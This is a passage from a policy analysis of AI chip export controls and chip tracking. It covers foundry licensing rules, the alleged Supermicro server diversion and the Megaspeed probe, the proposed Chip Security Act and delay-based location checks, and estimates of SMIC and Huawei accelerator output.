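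The presumption at 16/14 nm dates from January 2025, although Tom's Hardware also presents it as new. What is new is that some designers have lost the easiest way to overcome it, including for chips that could hardly be accelerators. The largest printable die is roughly 800 square millimetres, so fitting 30 billion transistors on one takes a density of more than 37 million per square millimetre, which the older processes in this class generally don't reach. A single-die television chip made in such a process is therefore below the limit, but TSMC now needs a licence for it if its designer is Chinese.

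Chinese phone makers can instead buy processors from MediaTek or the American company Qualcomm, both of which are approved designers. The delays are worse for a company that has designed its own processor and planned a phone around it.

### What Taiwan and South Korea have at stake

Taiwan and South Korea have their own export laws. Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act requires permits for strategic high-tech goods, and in June 2025 the government added Huawei and SMIC to the list of companies subject to special restrictions. South Korea's Foreign Trade Act also requires permission to export strategic goods, and a separate law gives the government some control over transfers of "national core technologies", which include advanced chip processes.

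Either government could in principle require exporters to list the ECID of every accelerator as a condition of an export permit. This would give the records a basis in local law, and Taiwanese or South Korean officials could check them. But the permits would not cover accelerators that stayed in the country. Laws that protect chip technology might also make it hard for a foundry to show its yields to foreign inspectors.

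BIS already relies on these governments to some extent. It says it trusts designers from Taiwan and the other eligible countries because those countries belong to export-control agreements, have legal powers to prevent diversion, or have their own interest in preventing it. Taiwan is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main multilateral agreement on such goods, so the reasons that apply to it are its laws and interests. It has a strong interest in preventing diversion because China claims the island and Taiwan depends on American military support.

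Taiwan can probably also bear the commercial cost. Analysts quoted by World Journal expect irregular shipments and higher compliance costs in the short term, but think that demand for computing will move rather than disappear. For instance, if a data centre in Malaysia loses its Chinese tenants, an American company may build one elsewhere with chips from the same foundry. World Journal reports no statement from the Taiwanese government.

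South Korea has more to lose, because Samsung's foundry business is far smaller than TSMC's and needs customers like the Chinese AI companies that cannot get enough Nvidia chips. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, describes fears for South Korean packaging companies as well. At least six South Korean companies, including Samsung, were on the original list of approved OSATs. This status helped them win customers, since a designer in Southeast Asia could avoid needing a licence by having one of them package its chips. It is much less of an advantage now that BIS no longer accepts their attestations for such designers.

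South Korean companies also depend on American permission to run their memory plants in China. According to Liu, Samsung made 30 per cent of its NAND storage memory in China in 2025, while SK Hynix made about 37 per cent of its NAND and 35 per cent of its working memory there. That year the US government decided to end the exemption that let these plants import American equipment without individual licences. KBS World's *Trump Administration Ends Waiver for Samsung, SK hynix Chip Plants in China* reports that the plants could continue to operate but not expand or modernise, and that the Commerce Department expected about 1,000 additional licence applications a year. TSMC lost the same exemption but produced less in China.

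The United States can thus put pressure on Samsung through several parts of its business at once. A dispute over foundry records could affect licences for spare parts in Xi'an, even if no official openly linked the two. Samsung therefore has good reason to comply, as does the South Korean government to want clearer limits on what the United States can demand.

### How far compulsion can go

In November 2026, two of the world's most important chipmakers reportedly stopped selling profitable products within three days of the rule's release, without a treaty or new laws in Taiwan or South Korea. On this evidence, they would probably also comply if BIS ordered them to serialise their accelerators.

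But a suspension is much easier to check than a registry. A customer will notice immediately if its processors fail to arrive, whereas if a foundry makes 41,000 chips and reports 40,000, nobody outside the plant may notice. What happened in November shows that TSMC and Samsung take a clear prohibition seriously, but it is much weaker evidence that their records would be complete.

TSMC's management would gain little by falsifying the records, because the profit on a few thousand secret accelerators is trivial compared with the risk of losing American suppliers. Fear of penalties is therefore probably enough to keep the company itself honest. That fear is less of a deterrent to an employee who sells working dies as scrap, and BIS cannot compare the scrap with the records unless Taiwan admits BIS inspectors or does the check for them. Mass balance requires this kind of help, which is harder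 to compel than a halt in deliveries.

The burden also falls partly on companies that have nothing to do with accelerators. In 2025 BIS expected its foundry rule to produce 375 extra licence applications a year. It then removed the attestations that had spared many designers from applying. Examining phone processors leaves BIS less time for suspicious AI chips, and a start-up may run out of money while it waits. BIS could reduce this burden by allowing attestations again for single dies that are too small or too old to be useful as accelerators.

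Resentment is harder to measure, but BIS has given companies some reason for it. National Law Review mocks the agency's claim that renting computing power to Chinese companies had been illegal since 2023, because many companies had understood it to be legal. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department could use import restrictions or additions to the Entity List against countries that tolerate evasion. The rules have also changed several times in less than two years. A foundry in this position is likely to do only what the rules require, and it may hesitate to install an expensive tracking system that the next administration could abandon.

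A more fundamental worry is that foundries will stop using American technology to escape the rule. This seems unlikely for TSMC and Samsung in the near future. A plant's chips fall under the rule if even one essential machine is American, so replacing only some of the American machines would bring no legal benefit. The foundries would have to replace all their equipment from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, as well as American design software and any other technology the rule covers. Many of their best customers are also American and would be unlikely to welcome the attempt.

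Their Chinese customers have a simpler option, which is to move their orders to a Chinese foundry. SMIC doesn't currently have enough capacity to take them all, according to Asianet Newsable. But a phone company that has waited months for an American licence will be more willing to help pay for new Chinese plants, which could later make accelerators. The foreign direct product rule can formally apply to chips from those plants too, if the plants contain American machines. But Washington has already restricted SMIC's supplies, so it has much less leverage over SMIC than over TSMC.

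## Diversion after sale and the Chip Security Act

Even if TSMC recorded every die correctly and Nvidia registered every accelerator, both records could go out of date after the first sale. Two American investigations that drew attention in 2026 concern what happened to Nvidia's products after companies in Southeast Asia bought them. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require regular checks on where exported accelerators are.

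### Replica servers

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three people connected with Supermicro, an American company that builds AI servers. They were a co-founder who sat on its board, a manager in its Taiwan office, and an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the three directed a company in Southeast Asia, which the prosecutors call Company-1, to buy about $2.5 billion of Supermicro's servers in 2024 and 2025, and large numbers of these went to China without a licence. The prosecutors have to prove these allegations in court. Supermicro is not a defendant, and its chief executive says the three deceived the company.

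Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its site in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics firm repacked them for shipment to China. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, adds that the servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 GPUs.

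If a chip registry had existed, its entries could have been correct up to the delivery to Company-1. It would have listed each GPU by its ECID, along with its board, server and owner. When the servers left for China, Company-1 would not have reported the move, and the registry would still have shown them in Southeast Asia.

As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits. The indictment alleges that the two Supermicro employees worked to remove the holds, and that the manager in Taiwan arranged for a friendly auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it bought. The defendants also allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas of Supermicro's servers. Supermicro's auditors visited one warehouse in August 2025.

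The US Commerce Department planned its own check for December 2025. Prosecutors say that before the check, the broker and an associate moved labels and serial-number stickers onto replicas and their boxes, and that a surveillance camera recorded them. The defendants had allegedly set up some of these replicas for the August audit too, which suggests that the audit had not exposed the replicas. The Department of Justice did not say whether the replicas also deceived the government's inspectors.

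The serial numbers were therefore part of the deception. An inspector who counted the boxes and compared the stickers with Supermicro's invoices might have found nothing wrong, because a sticker identifies a server only while it is attached to that server. A replica has no working GPU, so it could not have returned an ECID or signed a challenge with a key fused into the chip. If every server in the warehouse was a replica, testing one would have exposed the deception. But an inspector who sees only sealed boxes lacks the electrical power, equipment and list of expected chips that the test needs.

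A factory record would have been more useful after the diversion. If the authorities had found one of the GPUs in a Chinese data centre, they could have used its ECID to trace it to a particular Supermicro server and that server's sale to Company-1. They could then have asked to see the rest of the order before anyone had time to prepare a warehouse.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Much less is public about Megaspeed, a Singaporean company. The Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement with the Commerce Department in November that Commerce had begun in 2024 to investigate possible export violations. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Department of Justice later took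 over the criminal investigation.

The statement announced no charges and included nothing about serial numbers or how many chips the agents counted. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), a lawyers' commentary, points out that the departments identified neither the goods nor the rules involved. The official account therefore does not show whether any chips were missing.

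Without a registry, the investigators had to rely on what Nvidia and Megaspeed could show them. Nvidia knows its own customers, but an accelerator may pass through a server manufacturer and a distributor before it reaches its user, and Nvidia may not know about the later sales. With a registry, BIS could have looked up every chip in Megaspeed's name, including those bought through others, and taken the list to Singapore.

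Commerce did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that Senator Maria Cantwell accused the department of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who says Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia stopped selling to it and asks whether Nvidia's ban covered two Megaspeed subsidiaries. RedState is a partisan outlet and neither department has confirmed the claim, so it is only a lead. But it points to a weakness of such lists, which block companies by name and may miss a subsidiary or reseller. Investigators can trace a chip's serial number through any of these companies, provided each one reports its purchase.

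RedState also reports, citing two unnamed sources, that Singapore asked Washington for help tracing server shipments and received little. If so, a list of serial numbers that both governments could consult would have met part of the request.

### How many chips have been smuggled

The best-known estimate, from Grunewald and Fist's 2025 paper for CNAS, is that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because Grunewald and Fist had to work from indirect evidence, such as press reports of smuggling. The estimate predates the Supermicro charges.

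As a rough check, the $2.5 billion of servers in those charges would equal 62,500 accelerators at $40,000 each, the price CNAS assumed in 2023. Prosecutors did not give a number of chips. The true figure is probably lower, because a server's price also covers its processors, memory and other parts, and because some of the servers may not have gone to China. An FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers", but 62,500 GPUs would fill about 7,800 servers with eight GPUs each, which is more consistent with the thousands of replicas. Tens of thousands of GPUs seems a reasonable estimate.

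If so, one buyer could account for a considerable part of CNAS's median, though its purchases were spread over two years. The pace was uneven. The prosecutors say servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. By the same arithmetic, those servers held up to 12,750 accelerators, more than enough for a cluster of 10,000.

Court cases give only a minimum estimate of smuggling, since they leave out smugglers nobody caught. In their November statement, the two departments counted 17 defendants in six investigations involving semiconductors worth billions of dollars.

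With a registry, officials could better estimate how many chips are missing by checking a random sample of exported accelerators. If owners could not produce 30 out of 1,000, the estimated missing share would be about 3 per cent, or between 2 and 4 per cent allowing for ordinary sampling error. For a million exported accelerators, that would mean 20,000 to 40,000 missing. Careless bookkeeping would account for some of these, but the range would still be far narrower than the present one.

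### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) with members of both parties in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, a week after the Supermicro charges became public, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Asianet Newsable reports that supporters in Congress cited those charges and a House committee's earlier finding that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips.

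The newest public text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered to the annual defence bill in late June. It covers the data-centre accelerators that BIS controls, including those in category 3A090, and the computers that contain them. It excludes ordinary central processors, network switches and anything neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

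Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered product exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow a reliable check on whether the product has illegally gone to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to any other country Commerce names. The amendment allows four kinds of mechanism, which need not be in the chip, and Commerce may choose different ones for different regions and companies.

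| Permitted mechanism | How it works | What it might have done in the Supermicro case |
|---|---|---|
| Audit or inventory | Someone periodically checks the products at the buyer's approved site | Exposed the replicas if the auditor tested the chips, but perhaps not if the auditor read labels |
| Attestation by a trusted company | A company based in the United States, or another that Commerce considers reliable, confirms that it can account for all its chips | Probably nothing, since Company-1 would have had to be ruled out as unreliable first |
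| Location signal | The chip answers a trusted server, which measures the delay | Shown that the GPUs did not answer from Southeast Asia |
| Other methods | Commerce decides whether they give enough confidence | Depends on the method |

The second option would suit a company like Microsoft, which runs its own data centres abroad. To use it, an American company would have to certify that it keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The disposal requirement would close one gap in a registry, since owners could otherwise report working chips as scrap.

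The deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law. The last column shows the dates that would apply if the president signed it on 31 December 2026.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Commerce issues the final rule, and exported products need a mechanism | One year | 31 December 2027 |
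| Commerce completes its first assessment of stronger mechanisms | Two years | 31 December 2028 |
| Commerce may make stronger mechanisms compulsory | Two more years | 31 December 2030 |

The rule would cover products already abroad only if someone re-exported or transferred them, although Commerce could use a separate power to check those that stayed where they were. The Act would impose no requirements on chips inside the United States.

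The reporting duties have become weaker. The version that the committee approved in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), required the final rule to make companies tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. The June amendment says only that the rule "may include" such a duty. This matters because a smuggler has more time if a location check fails and nobody tells BIS.

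Commerce could also keep a record of each covered product's location and current user, but would not have to. It could demand information for the record from anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing an exported product. The record would be an export registry much like the one CNAS proposed in 2023. Rehman wants it to be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify compliance with a treaty.

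The Act's most important clause for a registry that starts at the factory is an exemption for companies that fabricate chips but do not design them. The Act would not direct Commerce to apply the security requirements to these companies. Intel could therefore have duties for its own accelerators, but TSMC would have none for Nvidia's. Commerce could apparently still demand information from TSMC for the optional record, because that power extends to manufacturers. It would have little reason to do so unless it wanted the record to include more than exporters already report.

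The Act would not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or any location check that needs physical changes to hardware. Commerce could waive the Act's requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and that its other powers could not deal with competition from foreign chips that the rules do not cover.

The Act was not yet law on 4 December 2026. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators then had to combine the two. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg's Eastland that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, had agreed on 3 December to include the Chip Security Act and two other measures on China. They also said the bills had changed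 very little. Congress still had to publish the combined text and vote on it. It has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act's chances are good, but its details may differ from the June version.

### Locating a chip by the delay of its signal

In the location check that the Act describes, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the accelerator a challenge to sign and times the reply. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes time *t*, the chip cannot be farther away than

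*d* = *c* × *t* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light. A round trip of 10 milliseconds leaves at most 5 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres.

This would be enough for a landmark in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds is not there. Taiwan is harder because only about 130 kilometres of sea separate it from mainland China at the narrowest point. A landmark on that coast would need a response within roughly 0.85 milliseconds to rule out the chip being on the mainland.

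A chip that has not been smuggled usually looks farther away than it is, because light travels through glass fibre at about two thirds of its full speed and cables rarely follow a straight line. If 1,000 kilometres of cable connect the landmark to a chip 700 kilometres away, a signal takes 10 milliseconds to go there and back, even if the equipment in between adds no delay. The landmark should still use the full speed of light to calculate distance, because a smuggler could use a faster connection such as a radio link.

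The chip also needs time to sign. If that took 50 milliseconds, the limit in the last example would grow from 1,500 to 9,000 kilometres, which is nearly useless. The landmark can subtract the known signing time, provided that no one can make the chip sign faster. It can also repeat the test and keep the quickest result, since a busy network only adds delay.

It is hard to make a distant chip look near, because a smuggler would have to steal the chip's key or interfere with the landmark. The smuggler could place an ordinary computer next to the landmark, but it could not answer challenges by itself without the key. If it passed them on to a GPU in China, the detour would make the GPU look farther away.

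A slow answer is harder to interpret, because the chip may be in China or a cable may be broken. A chip that does not answer at all may be in a warehouse with no power. Several landmarks in different directions can narrow down a chip's position. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University for an accuracy of about 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Shenzhen but not two warehouses in Singapore.

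### Is chip tracking feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and one of the Act's sponsors, has said that Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could of course do the tracking. He said they never put this in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review in November. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

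Foster supports the bill, and there is no independent record of the conversations, but Nvidia's later conduct makes his account more believable. On 30 November, the company announced that neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool is free and that Nvidia presented the requirement as a way to combat smuggling and diversion. An earlier Tom's Hardware article, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, covered a reported requirement that providers in the region join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

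TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains how the software works. The customer installs a small program on each server, which collects operating data without changing anything and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. Customers can use the results to show BIS which GPUs they have and where they are. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the system estimates location partly from communication delays, but Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will establish locations during an audit.

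Fleet Intelligence supports three generations of GPUs, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but TecnoAndroid mentions cryptographic proof of a GPU's identity only for the last two. Hopper includes the H100 and H200, which appear in the Supermicro indictment alongside the newer B200. If the software doesn't use the keys that Nvidia fused into Hopper chips, it has to rely on a server owned by the company under inspection to identify them accurately.

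TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. This is strong evidence that tracking is feasible, but much weaker evidence that it works against smugglers, because the customers who have installed the software so far presumably had nothing to hide. The number is also small compared with the roughly one million controlled accelerators that CNAS thought were abroad in 2023. Nvidia has announced neither a starting date for the new requirement nor a penalty for ignoring it.

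Under the June amendment, a company could comply through audits alone, which are plainly feasible. The industry association's objection may have been fairer against a stricter form of tracking, in which every GPU must prove its location or stop working. Foster wants to go further than the amendment and says he will propose a law in 2027 under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate, with a check before each chip can connect.

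### Inspections that the buyer expects

Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, and Rehman's main objection to the Act applies to these visits too. The Act calls for "periodic" audits, which an owner may be able to predict. Rehman argues that inspections must be random or come at very short notice, so that the owner can't move things before the inspectors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the Supermicro case supports the argument, since the alleged preparations for the December check would have required knowing about it in advance.

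Surprise inspections are difficult to arrange abroad. American officials need the host government's consent, and they visited Megaspeed in Singapore with local police, so at least two governments knew of the visit. A company's own auditors need the customer to let them in. CNAS's proposal to have owners send in randomly chosen chips at short notice avoids some of these problems, but it is impractical for GPUs soldered to large boards.

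An unannounced inspector who read only the labels could still accept replicas that were already in place. It would be better to choose servers at random on the day, switch them on and compare the keys inside with the list of what the buyer received. Location signals can help decide which buyers to inspect first. A buyer that has taken delivery of 5,000 GPUs and connected none of them should be visited before one whose GPUs all respond quickly from the right country.

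That last signal would have been useful with Company-1, which claimed to be storing its servers. Storage is a plausible excuse for a few weeks, because a data centre's power connection may be late. The June amendment sets no time limit, but Commerce could add one in the final rule, requiring each GPU to respond once or be tested by an inspector within, for example, 90 days of delivery.

### Buyers who distrust the checks

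Foreign cloud companies have reason to dislike this system because Fleet Intelligence sends operating data to Nvidia, which will help the American government with audits. Even if the data contains nothing from customers' work, it may reveal how many GPUs a company has and how busy they are. TecnoAndroid expects the audits to raise practical questions for European providers. The June amendment takes some of these concerns into account by directing Commerce to clarify how the rules can work in countries whose laws protect privacy or require data to stay in the country.

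China has expressed distrust most openly. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker accelerator made for the Chinese market, and referred to American calls for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. Buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf might reasonably have similar concerns, because a government that can find a chip may later want to switch it off. The June amendment would not direct Commerce to require an off switch, but a later law could, and Foster's planned licences would be close to an off switch.

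Nvidia has made the program on the customer's server open source, so buyers can check what it sends, but not what happens to the data afterwards. In the delay method, a landmark needs only the chip's public key and the time of its answer, so an independent body or the host country could run it and report only the failures. Buyers would probably accept that more readily than a constant stream of data to Nvidia. If many of them refused and bought Chinese accelerators instead, the United States would lose the sales and any chance of knowing where the chips were.

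### The list behind the checks

Location signals and inspections provide recent evidence of where a chip is, which a factory record does not. But they work only for chips that somebody already knows to look for. Suppose a neocloud buys 10,000 GPUs, sends 600 of them to China and installs Fleet Intelligence on the other 9,400. Every GPU in the system would report the right location. To notice the missing 600, Nvidia or BIS has to compare these reports with a list of the 10,000 GPUs that the neocloud received. The neocloud may say that 500 have broken down, which would match an annual failure rate of 5 per cent, so the list also has to show where the broken ones went.

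Nvidia could compile such a list from its own sales records and the records of the companies that build its servers. This may be enough for an American agency that wants to find diverted Nvidia chips, although the landmarks would still depend on the keys written at the factory.

The sales list cannot be used to find working dies that somebody sold as scrap, or accelerators that another company like Sophgo ordered under a false description. Finding those would require the foundry's own count. The Act's optional record would not include that count, because Commerce would collect information on products that companies export, and companies do not file export declarations for dies that the factory has written off.

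## SMIC and Huawei: production outside a US-led registry

BIS has much less leverage over China's SMIC than over TSMC or Samsung. SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces 7 nm-class logic chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. That makes it the only domestic source of silicon for Huawei's Ascend accelerators and those of Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer.

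### From the Ascend 910C to the 950

Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print its chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. To draw lines finer than these can print in one exposure, it exposes the same layer several times with shifted patterns, which takes longer and causes more errors. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's process for Rubin, Nvidia's newest accelerator, fits about 224 million. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on N+3, which found that SMIC had increased transistor density again but that the chip was still much less efficient than its foreign rivals.

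Defects make large dies expensive. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is

*e*<sup>−*DA*</sup>,

where *D* is the number of defects per square millimetre and *A* the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone processor with a yield of 70 per cent, which implies about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. At the same defect rate, the dies in Huawei's last two accelerators would do much worse.

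| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each large die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Sites per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 18 per cent | 35 per cent |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Two-die accelerators per wafer | 7 | 25 |

The 70 per cent figure is an assumption, and Huawei can still use some faulty dies by disabling the damaged part. But the calculation may explain why Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950. Many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC through Sophgo's order, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

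The change reduced performance. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same theoretical performance. A 950 is equivalent to about 0.5 H100s, and the older 910C to about 0.8. The comparison is not exact, because Epoch AI had to use a different number format for the 910C, but the drop is close to the 40 per cent reduction in silicon.

### Memory and annual output

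High-bandwidth memory is even scarcer in China than advanced logic. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce it in quantity. Huawei therefore sells two versions of the 950. The 950PR probably uses a slower, more plentiful kind of memory, and Huawei intends it for processing prompts, which depends more on arithmetic than on memory bandwidth. The 950DT has two and a half times the memory bandwidth of the 950PR and suits generating answers.

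Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The last column below breaks down the total of 880,000 H100 equivalents by chip model.

| Model | Likely source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese, slower than HBM | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
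| 910C | Old foreign stock, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 345,000 |

The estimate matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million units, but the two may not be independent. Half of the estimated total is the 950PR figure, which is Huawei's reported production target and also appears in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Huawei says that customers have installed more than 1,000 "super-nodes" of 910Cs, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*. If each is the standard system of 384 chips, they contain more than 384,000 accelerators, which is consistent with Epoch AI's figure of 610,000 910Cs for late 2024 and 2025.

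Wafer supply may not be the main limit on Huawei this year. The 950s in the table need 2.14 million large dies, or about 43,000 wafers at the yields calculated above. *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (Reuters, 2026) puts China's advanced output at just under 20,000 wafers, and Tom's Hardware's account of the same plans implies that this is a monthly figure. Huawei's 950s would then take two or three months of that output. But Huawei's phone processors and other designers' chips need the same production lines. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's capacity as a more immediate constraint on China than the ability to design chips.

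According to Reuters, Chinese chipmakers want to reach 100,000 wafers within one to two years and add another 500,000 by 2030. Tom's Hardware gives half a million as the total for 2030, and reports that Huawei is adding two plants whose ownership is unclear. Huawei also intends to double performance with each new generation. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that the Ascend 960DT is due in early 2027, the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20 per cent, so Epoch AI expects most of the improvement up to 2028 to come from putting more silicon in each package, which would use more wafers per accelerator.

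### China's share of new computing power

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million accelerators in 2026. Huawei would make a fifth of the two companies' chips that year. But Nvidia's chips would equal 23 million H100s in computing power, so Huawei's share of the combined computing power would be only 3.7 per cent.

China's share of the world total differs from this because other companies also design AI chips. Huawei makes about 80 per cent of China's domestic AI computing power by Epoch AI's estimate, so all Chinese designers together would produce about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, or 4.6 per cent of the combined total with Nvidia. But Google, AMD and other designers outside China add to the world total. If they added 10 million H100 equivalents (an invented figure), China's share would fall to 3.2 per cent. At the top of Epoch AI's margin of error, Huawei makes 6 per cent as much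 computing power as Nvidia, which would put China's share at about 7 per cent if Nvidia were the only producer outside China. A range of 3 to 7 per cent therefore seems reasonable for 2026, with the true figure probably in the lower half.

The range measures theoretical arithmetic capacity, and Huawei's software wastes more of that capacity than Nvidia's does. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, could not complete a run, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei is less far behind in memory bandwidth, which often matters more than arithmetic for generating text. If it used only Chinese-made HBM, the chips it produced in 2028 would have about 1 per cent of the total arithmetic capacity of Nvidia's but 3.2 per cent of the bandwidth.

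### Coverage and leakage

A registry misses the chips of foundries that do not take part, and also those that leak out of foundries that do. If participating foundries make a share *s* of all computing power and a fraction *l* of it escapes the registry, the untracked share is

*u* = (1 − *s*) + *s* × *l*.

With participation *s* = 0.90 and leakage *l* = 0.02, 11.8 per cent of computing power is untracked. Halving leakage lowers this to 10.9 per cent, whereas raising participation to 0.95 lowers it to 6.9 per cent. Recruiting foundries is not necessarily the better policy in other cases, because adding a percentage point of participation has about the same effect as removing a percentage point of leakage. It helps more in this example because participation can rise by 10 points, while leakage can fall by only 2.

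To estimate a realistic *l*, we can start with CNAS's median estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Nvidia sold 4.5 million accelerators in 2025, so the same number of smuggled chips that year would have been about 3 per cent of its sales. This is very rough, since CNAS's range was wide and a working registry would presumably reduce smuggling. The table applies 3 per cent to Epoch AI's figures, counting only Huawei and Nvidia and taking Nvidia's output in 2028 as 100 million H100 equivalents.

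| Case | Huawei's output, in million H100 equivalents | Share outside the registry | Untracked share, with leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, median estimate | 0.88 | 3.7 per cent | 6.6 per cent |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | 1 | 1.0 per cent | 4.0 per cent |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM | 11 | 9.9 per cent | 12.6 per cent |
| 2030, rapid growth in Chinese memory, Nvidia still at its 2028 level | 12 to 18 | 10.7 to 15.3 per cent | 13.4 to 17.8 per cent |

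The last two cases deliberately use assumptions that favor Huawei. Epoch AI calls the smuggling in the 2028 case implausible, because the memory would cost over $40 billion, and Nvidia is unlikely to stop growing in 2028. In the 2026 case, leakage accounts for 2.9 of the 6.6 points, so catching smugglers would increase coverage almost as much as persuading Huawei to report.

The gap hardly matters for export control. BIS could follow a GB300 from Arizona to Malaysia even if SMIC never reported a single wafer.

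An untracked share of 6.6 per cent would concern a treaty inspector far more than its size suggests, because almost all of it would be in one country. The smuggled chips CNAS describes also went to China. Huawei's output in 2026 alone would equal 88 clusters of 10,000 H100s, so an inspector with a perfect record of everything TSMC made still could not rule out a large Chinese training run.

### The argument about ghost chips

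In 2024, Sastry and colleagues argued that it would be difficult to build a plant that made untraced "ghost chips" anywhere near the state of the art. The name comes from ghost guns, which are privately made firearms without serial numbers. As a reason to trust a registry's count, the argument needs four premises, of which the last two are implicit:

- Advanced AI chips are extremely difficult to manufacture.
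- A newcomer's chips would therefore be well behind the best.
- Existing advanced foundries report to the registry, so untraced chips require a new plant.
- Chips that are well behind the best do not matter much.

SMIC's experience supports the claim that advanced chips are hard to make. It has had the Chinese government's support, a large protected market and years of practice with DUV machines, yet it reaches only half the transistor density of TSMC's process for Rubin. A smuggling ring or a small country would have no realistic chance of doing as well.

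Huawei is also well behind Nvidia, which is consistent with the argument. Epoch AI expects Huawei's accelerators to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. The first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's late-2024 B200 should be the 970, due in late 2028.

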